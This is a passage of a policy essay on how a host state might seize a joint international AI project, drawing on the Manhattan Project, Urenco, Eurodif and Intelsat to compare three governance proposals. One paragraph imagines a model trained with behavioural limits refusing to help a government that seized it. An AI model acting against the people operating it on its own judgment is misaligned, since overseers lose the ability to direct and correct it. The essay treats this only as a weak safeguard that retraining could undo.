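In the same year, Britain lost its place in a joint project whose main plants were all in the United States. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed at Quebec to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and that neither country would use it against anyone else without the other's consent. A year later they added that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both agreed to end it.

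In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, including allies. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their atomic agreements secret, so most members of Congress didn't know about them when they voted. Bostrom cites the episode as evidence that American commitments can be short-lived. The United States already owned the plants, so this was not a seizure in the ordinary sense, but Britain lost access to what they produced. A partner in an AI project would mainly stand to lose the same kind of access.

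Britain kept the knowledge of its returning scientists and a joint claim on uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. The ore gave it some leverage. In January 1948 the Americans resumed a limited exchange of information, and in return Britain let them have more of the ore and gave up its veto over the use of the bomb. By then Britain had decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. Close cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

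A public treaty would have fixed part of the problem, since Congress would have known it was breaking an agreement. But Britain also had no working plant, and it needed about six years to replace what it had lost. A partner shut out of a frontier AI project for that long might never catch up.

### Urenco and Eurodif

Two European uranium enrichment companies divided their plants and technology in different ways. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, to a low level for reactor fuel or a high level for bomb material.

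Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, under a treaty they signed in 1970. A committee of the three governments supervises it and must agree unanimously before its enrichment technology goes to anyone else. Each of the three countries now hosts a plant, so if one government seized the plant on its territory, the other two would still have theirs. None has tried, but they may have had little reason to, since they are close allies that can easily buy reactor fuel, and Britain already had nuclear weapons.

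Urenco's plant in New Mexico is a more demanding test, because it puts foreign technology inside the United States. Under a 1992 agreement, the American government may use the plant only for peaceful purposes. The centrifuges that enrich the uranium are "black boxes" that the American side may operate but not study. The US Department of Energy takes the agreement to mean that it can't use Urenco's uranium to fuel the reactors that make tritium for American warheads. It has instead used old stockpiles and paid for work on American centrifuges.

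The United States has respected foreign limits on a strategic plant on its own soil, even though this somewhat hindered its weapons programme. It could do so because its stockpiles gave it decades to find another source. The black boxes would not prevent it from using the plant in an emergency. Centrifuges can run for many years, so a state that seized the plant could keep enriching uranium even if it never learned to build more centrifuges. A state that seized installed AI chips could likewise keep using them without knowing how to make more.

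Urenco's worst failure was the theft of its centrifuge designs in the 1970s. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took them home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. A joint AI project would also have subcontractors in several countries, and model weights are much easier to copy and use than centrifuge designs.

France kept more control over Eurodif, which it founded with four other European countries in 1973. The only plant was in France, and the partners got enriched uranium but no access to the technology. Sweden soon left, and Iran took over Sweden's 10% share through a company it owned jointly with the French. Iran also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the plant.

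After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its nuclear contracts and asked for its money back. Iran and France argued for more than a decade, during which France delivered no uranium. Under a 1991 settlement, France repaid a total of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium from the Eurodif plant. As a shareholder with no plant or technology of its own, it could eventually recover its money but not obtain the uranium it had invested to get. France had a defence, since Iran had broken its own commitments first, but Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

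In 2005 a group of experts reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on whether more countries should share nuclear fuel plants. Their report, published as INFCIRC/640, describes one risk as "breakout", in which the host expels the foreign staff, leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspections end, and runs the plant alone. The group thought a multinational staff could make this harder, because partners who work in a plant see what the host is doing. They also recognised that sharing the work could spread the knowledge needed to build a secret plant elsewhere.

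Foreign staff can raise the alarm, but the police can remove them. They lower q, the share of the value that the host can still use, only if the facility works badly without them. That is more likely at an AI laboratory than at an enrichment plant. A host that expelled half of a laboratory's engineers would have trouble building the next model, though it would still have the finished model.

### Why the United States left Intelsat alone

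Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, its strongest member, had a majority of the votes but never took the organisation over. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat shows how allies could share a strategic technology on terms the United States would accept.

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Members invested and voted in proportion to their expected use of the network, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites.

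The allies got a limited check on this power. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

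These terms were temporary. To get a quick agreement, the Americans had promised to negotiate a permanent one later. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40% of the votes, however much the United States used the network. COMSAT also stopped managing the network, after a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States gave up a guaranteed majority because it had agreed to renegotiate, which is evidence in the design's favour.

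The United States, however, had little to gain by keeping control of Intelsat through force. One reason it built the network was to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a seizure would have turned them against it. Its armed forces had their own satellites for secret messages. It had also been able to build a system alone from the start, so it could have launched new satellites instead of taking Intelsat's.

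Members also owned the ground stations in their own countries. A call from New York to Paris needs a station at each end, so if France had closed its station, the Americans could not have connected the call even if they controlled the satellite. This made q in the seizure test very low, even without locks. AI does not have this protection, because a government that holds the weights and enough chips can use a model without anyone else's cooperation.

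Intelsat's survival is therefore better evidence that there was little temptation to seize it than that its voting rules protected it. The United States did later act against Intelsat's interests without seizing it, when President Ronald Reagan cleared the way in 1984 for private American companies to compete with it on international routes. By 2001 Intelsat had itself become a private company.

Forethought accepts that AGI would have greater military importance than communications satellites, but argues that AGI's enormous benefits could make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal. Those benefits are a good reason for countries to sign, but because they also raise V, they are a poor reason to expect the strongest country to comply. The paper leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

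### Who could seize a joint AI project

Three proposals for joint AI projects differ mainly in how much they would leave within reach of the United States.

| | Forethought's project | Belfield's partnership | Partnership of mid-sized powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts | The United States has half of the computing power, other founders the rest | The United States | A few of the members, which do not include the United States or China |
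| Who could seize | Mainly the United States | The United States | Any member that hosts a main site |
| What would stop them | Shared off-switches, split weights and sites abroad | Allies could withhold money, staff and chip supplies | Dependence on the other members, with no specific safeguard |

The philosopher William MacAskill's proposal, published by Forethought in 2026, draws on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out, but it could join later. The project would own the models and pay one or more existing companies to develop them.

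The plan gives more weight to the risk of an American takeover than the other two do, but it doesn't achieve the balance that the consultants wanted in 1946. If the eight other founders divided their half of the computing power equally, each would have about 6% of the total, an eighth of the American share. They could match the United States only by acting together. The draft treaty would also allow one of them to host their entire half. The United States could add chips from its private data centres to any it seized.

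A gap in the voting rules could matter more than the location of the chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15%, and countries that follow the rules 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies that bought shares would get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, including changes to the treaty.

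The proposal's summary closes this gap by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits that condition, and a final treaty would need to restore it. The final treaty would also need to treat the choice of security staff and off-switch software as major decisions. Otherwise the United States could use its ordinary majority to take control of the safeguards before anything else.

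The proposal also puts a safeguard in the models themselves. Major decisions would include setting limits on how the AI may behave, for example that it must not be loyal to any one country or person. Such a model might refuse to help a host that seized it. But a government with the complete weights, enough chips and some of the engineers could probably retrain it, so this safeguard would delay the host more than stop it.

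The first agreement would be temporary, as Intelsat's was. The members would replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The Americans gave up their majority in Intelsat as their technical lead was shrinking. But an American government that had just developed AGI might have a larger lead than ever, and so less reason to accept a smaller share. The partners should settle the permanent terms before AGI exists, while the United States still needs their chips.

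*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western technology companies. All the main data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Allies would contribute money, people and parts of the chip supply chain. The American government would consult its allies but probably make the decisions itself.

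The United States would hardly need to seize anything under this arrangement, since it could stop sharing. Belfield says dissatisfied allies could object or leave. They would have some leverage because the project would grow in stages, with a decision about the next data centre every year or two. An ally could refuse to pay for the next data centre, but without being able to take back its share of the last one. Threatening to leave would give allies very little leverage if the American government thought the current generation of models was good enough to win with.

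Belfield's model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States keeps the leading role. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from that programme because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion, and its factories made hundreds of parts for the plane. The programme found other suppliers, and Turkey did not get its planes. Makers of advanced chips would be harder to replace, but most of the allies in Belfield's plan do not make such chips.

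Belfield offers the allies one stronger form of protection. The project might send finished models to licensed organisations in each member country, which would run them locally. If the United States later shut an ally out, the ally could keep using the version it already had but would not get the next one. The monitoring meant to stop licensees from copying or altering a model could also give the United States a way to interfere with the version the ally kept.

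He considers outright nationalisation unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and taking them for less would bring lawsuits and damage the stock market. This gives Washington reason to treat the companies well, but it doesn't protect the allies, whom Washington could drop while continuing to pay the companies.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers, which would avoid the problem by leaving out both the United States and China. Countries with good researchers but too little computing power would pool their resources and host a few main sites among them. Members could share access to the models in proportion to their contributions.

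The blueprint doesn't cover what would happen if a member seized the site it hosted. With three main sites of equal size, a host that seized one would have a third of the computing power, and the other members would have two-thirds and their own copies of the models. This is closer to the balance of 1946 than anything a project with the United States could offer. EU courts might also give some protection to sites in the European Union. The members could further reduce the gain from seizure by publishing the weights, an option the blueprint leaves open, but anyone could then misuse them.

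The project would still depend on American chips, so the US government could hold up its growth without physically seizing anything. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest that members invest in making their own chips, which would take many years.

The partnership might also be safe from seizure mainly because its models would lag behind the frontier. According to the blueprint, large clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States held the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with about 1.1 million in the United States. The blueprint projects that a leading cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, but some sites already cost more than that if a gigawatt costs $50 billion, as Nvidia's chief executive estimated. The blueprint expresses hope that new methods will make up for the lack of chips. If they do, and France or Germany ends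 up hosting the world's best model, the members will want to have already agreed on a rule about seizure.

### Bostrom's objections and possible answers

Bostrom prefers his own model of open global investment, arguing that a joint government project would be slow to set up, expensive for taxpayers and unwelcome to the leading companies. The history of Intelsat suggests that setting one up need not be slow. As Forethought describes it, the founders signed their agreement only two years after Congress passed the law that started the process, and launched a satellite eight months later. But this was possible partly because the Europeans had no technology to bargain with. Forethought concedes that partners who supply essential chips and machines might hold out for better terms. These partners should be wary of a very quick agreement, because better terms are what would protect them from a takeover.

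The answers on money are more convincing. Belfield's partnership would include the companies and their investors, and Forethought's project would sell them equity. This also partly answers the objection from Bostrom that is most relevant to seizure: a project owned only by governments has no rich and influential shareholders to defend it. Private investors could buy up to 23% of Forethought's project. American investors would have reason to lobby against a takeover, although they might support one that paid them well.

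Bostrom concedes that foreign governments might prefer a joint project because its profits could escape American tax. Such an exemption would make seizure more tempting because it lowers T, what the host receives while it leaves the project alone. The United States would host half of an extremely profitable enterprise without collecting any tax from it. To make up for the lost tax, the partners could offer the host a fixed payment or a guaranteed amount of computing time.

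The security objection has the least satisfactory answer. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from many countries, some with diplomatic protection, could keep its models secret. Belfield also takes this worry seriously, citing Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Belfield would put the data centres in the United States under American guard, which makes theft harder but also makes an American takeover easier. Forethought's split weights would address both dangers, if engineers can make them work for models in daily use.

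Bostrom also points out that a joint project would not by itself stop countries from running their own, as the Soviet Union did with its satellite network. This may be the most serious gap in protection against seizure, because if the leading American companies stayed outside the project, the government could take them over and leave the project alone. Forethought therefore proposes that members ban the largest training runs outside the project unless the project approves them. The United States would have to enforce that ban against its own companies, and it would be giving up the easiest targets for seizure before its partners could make it comply.
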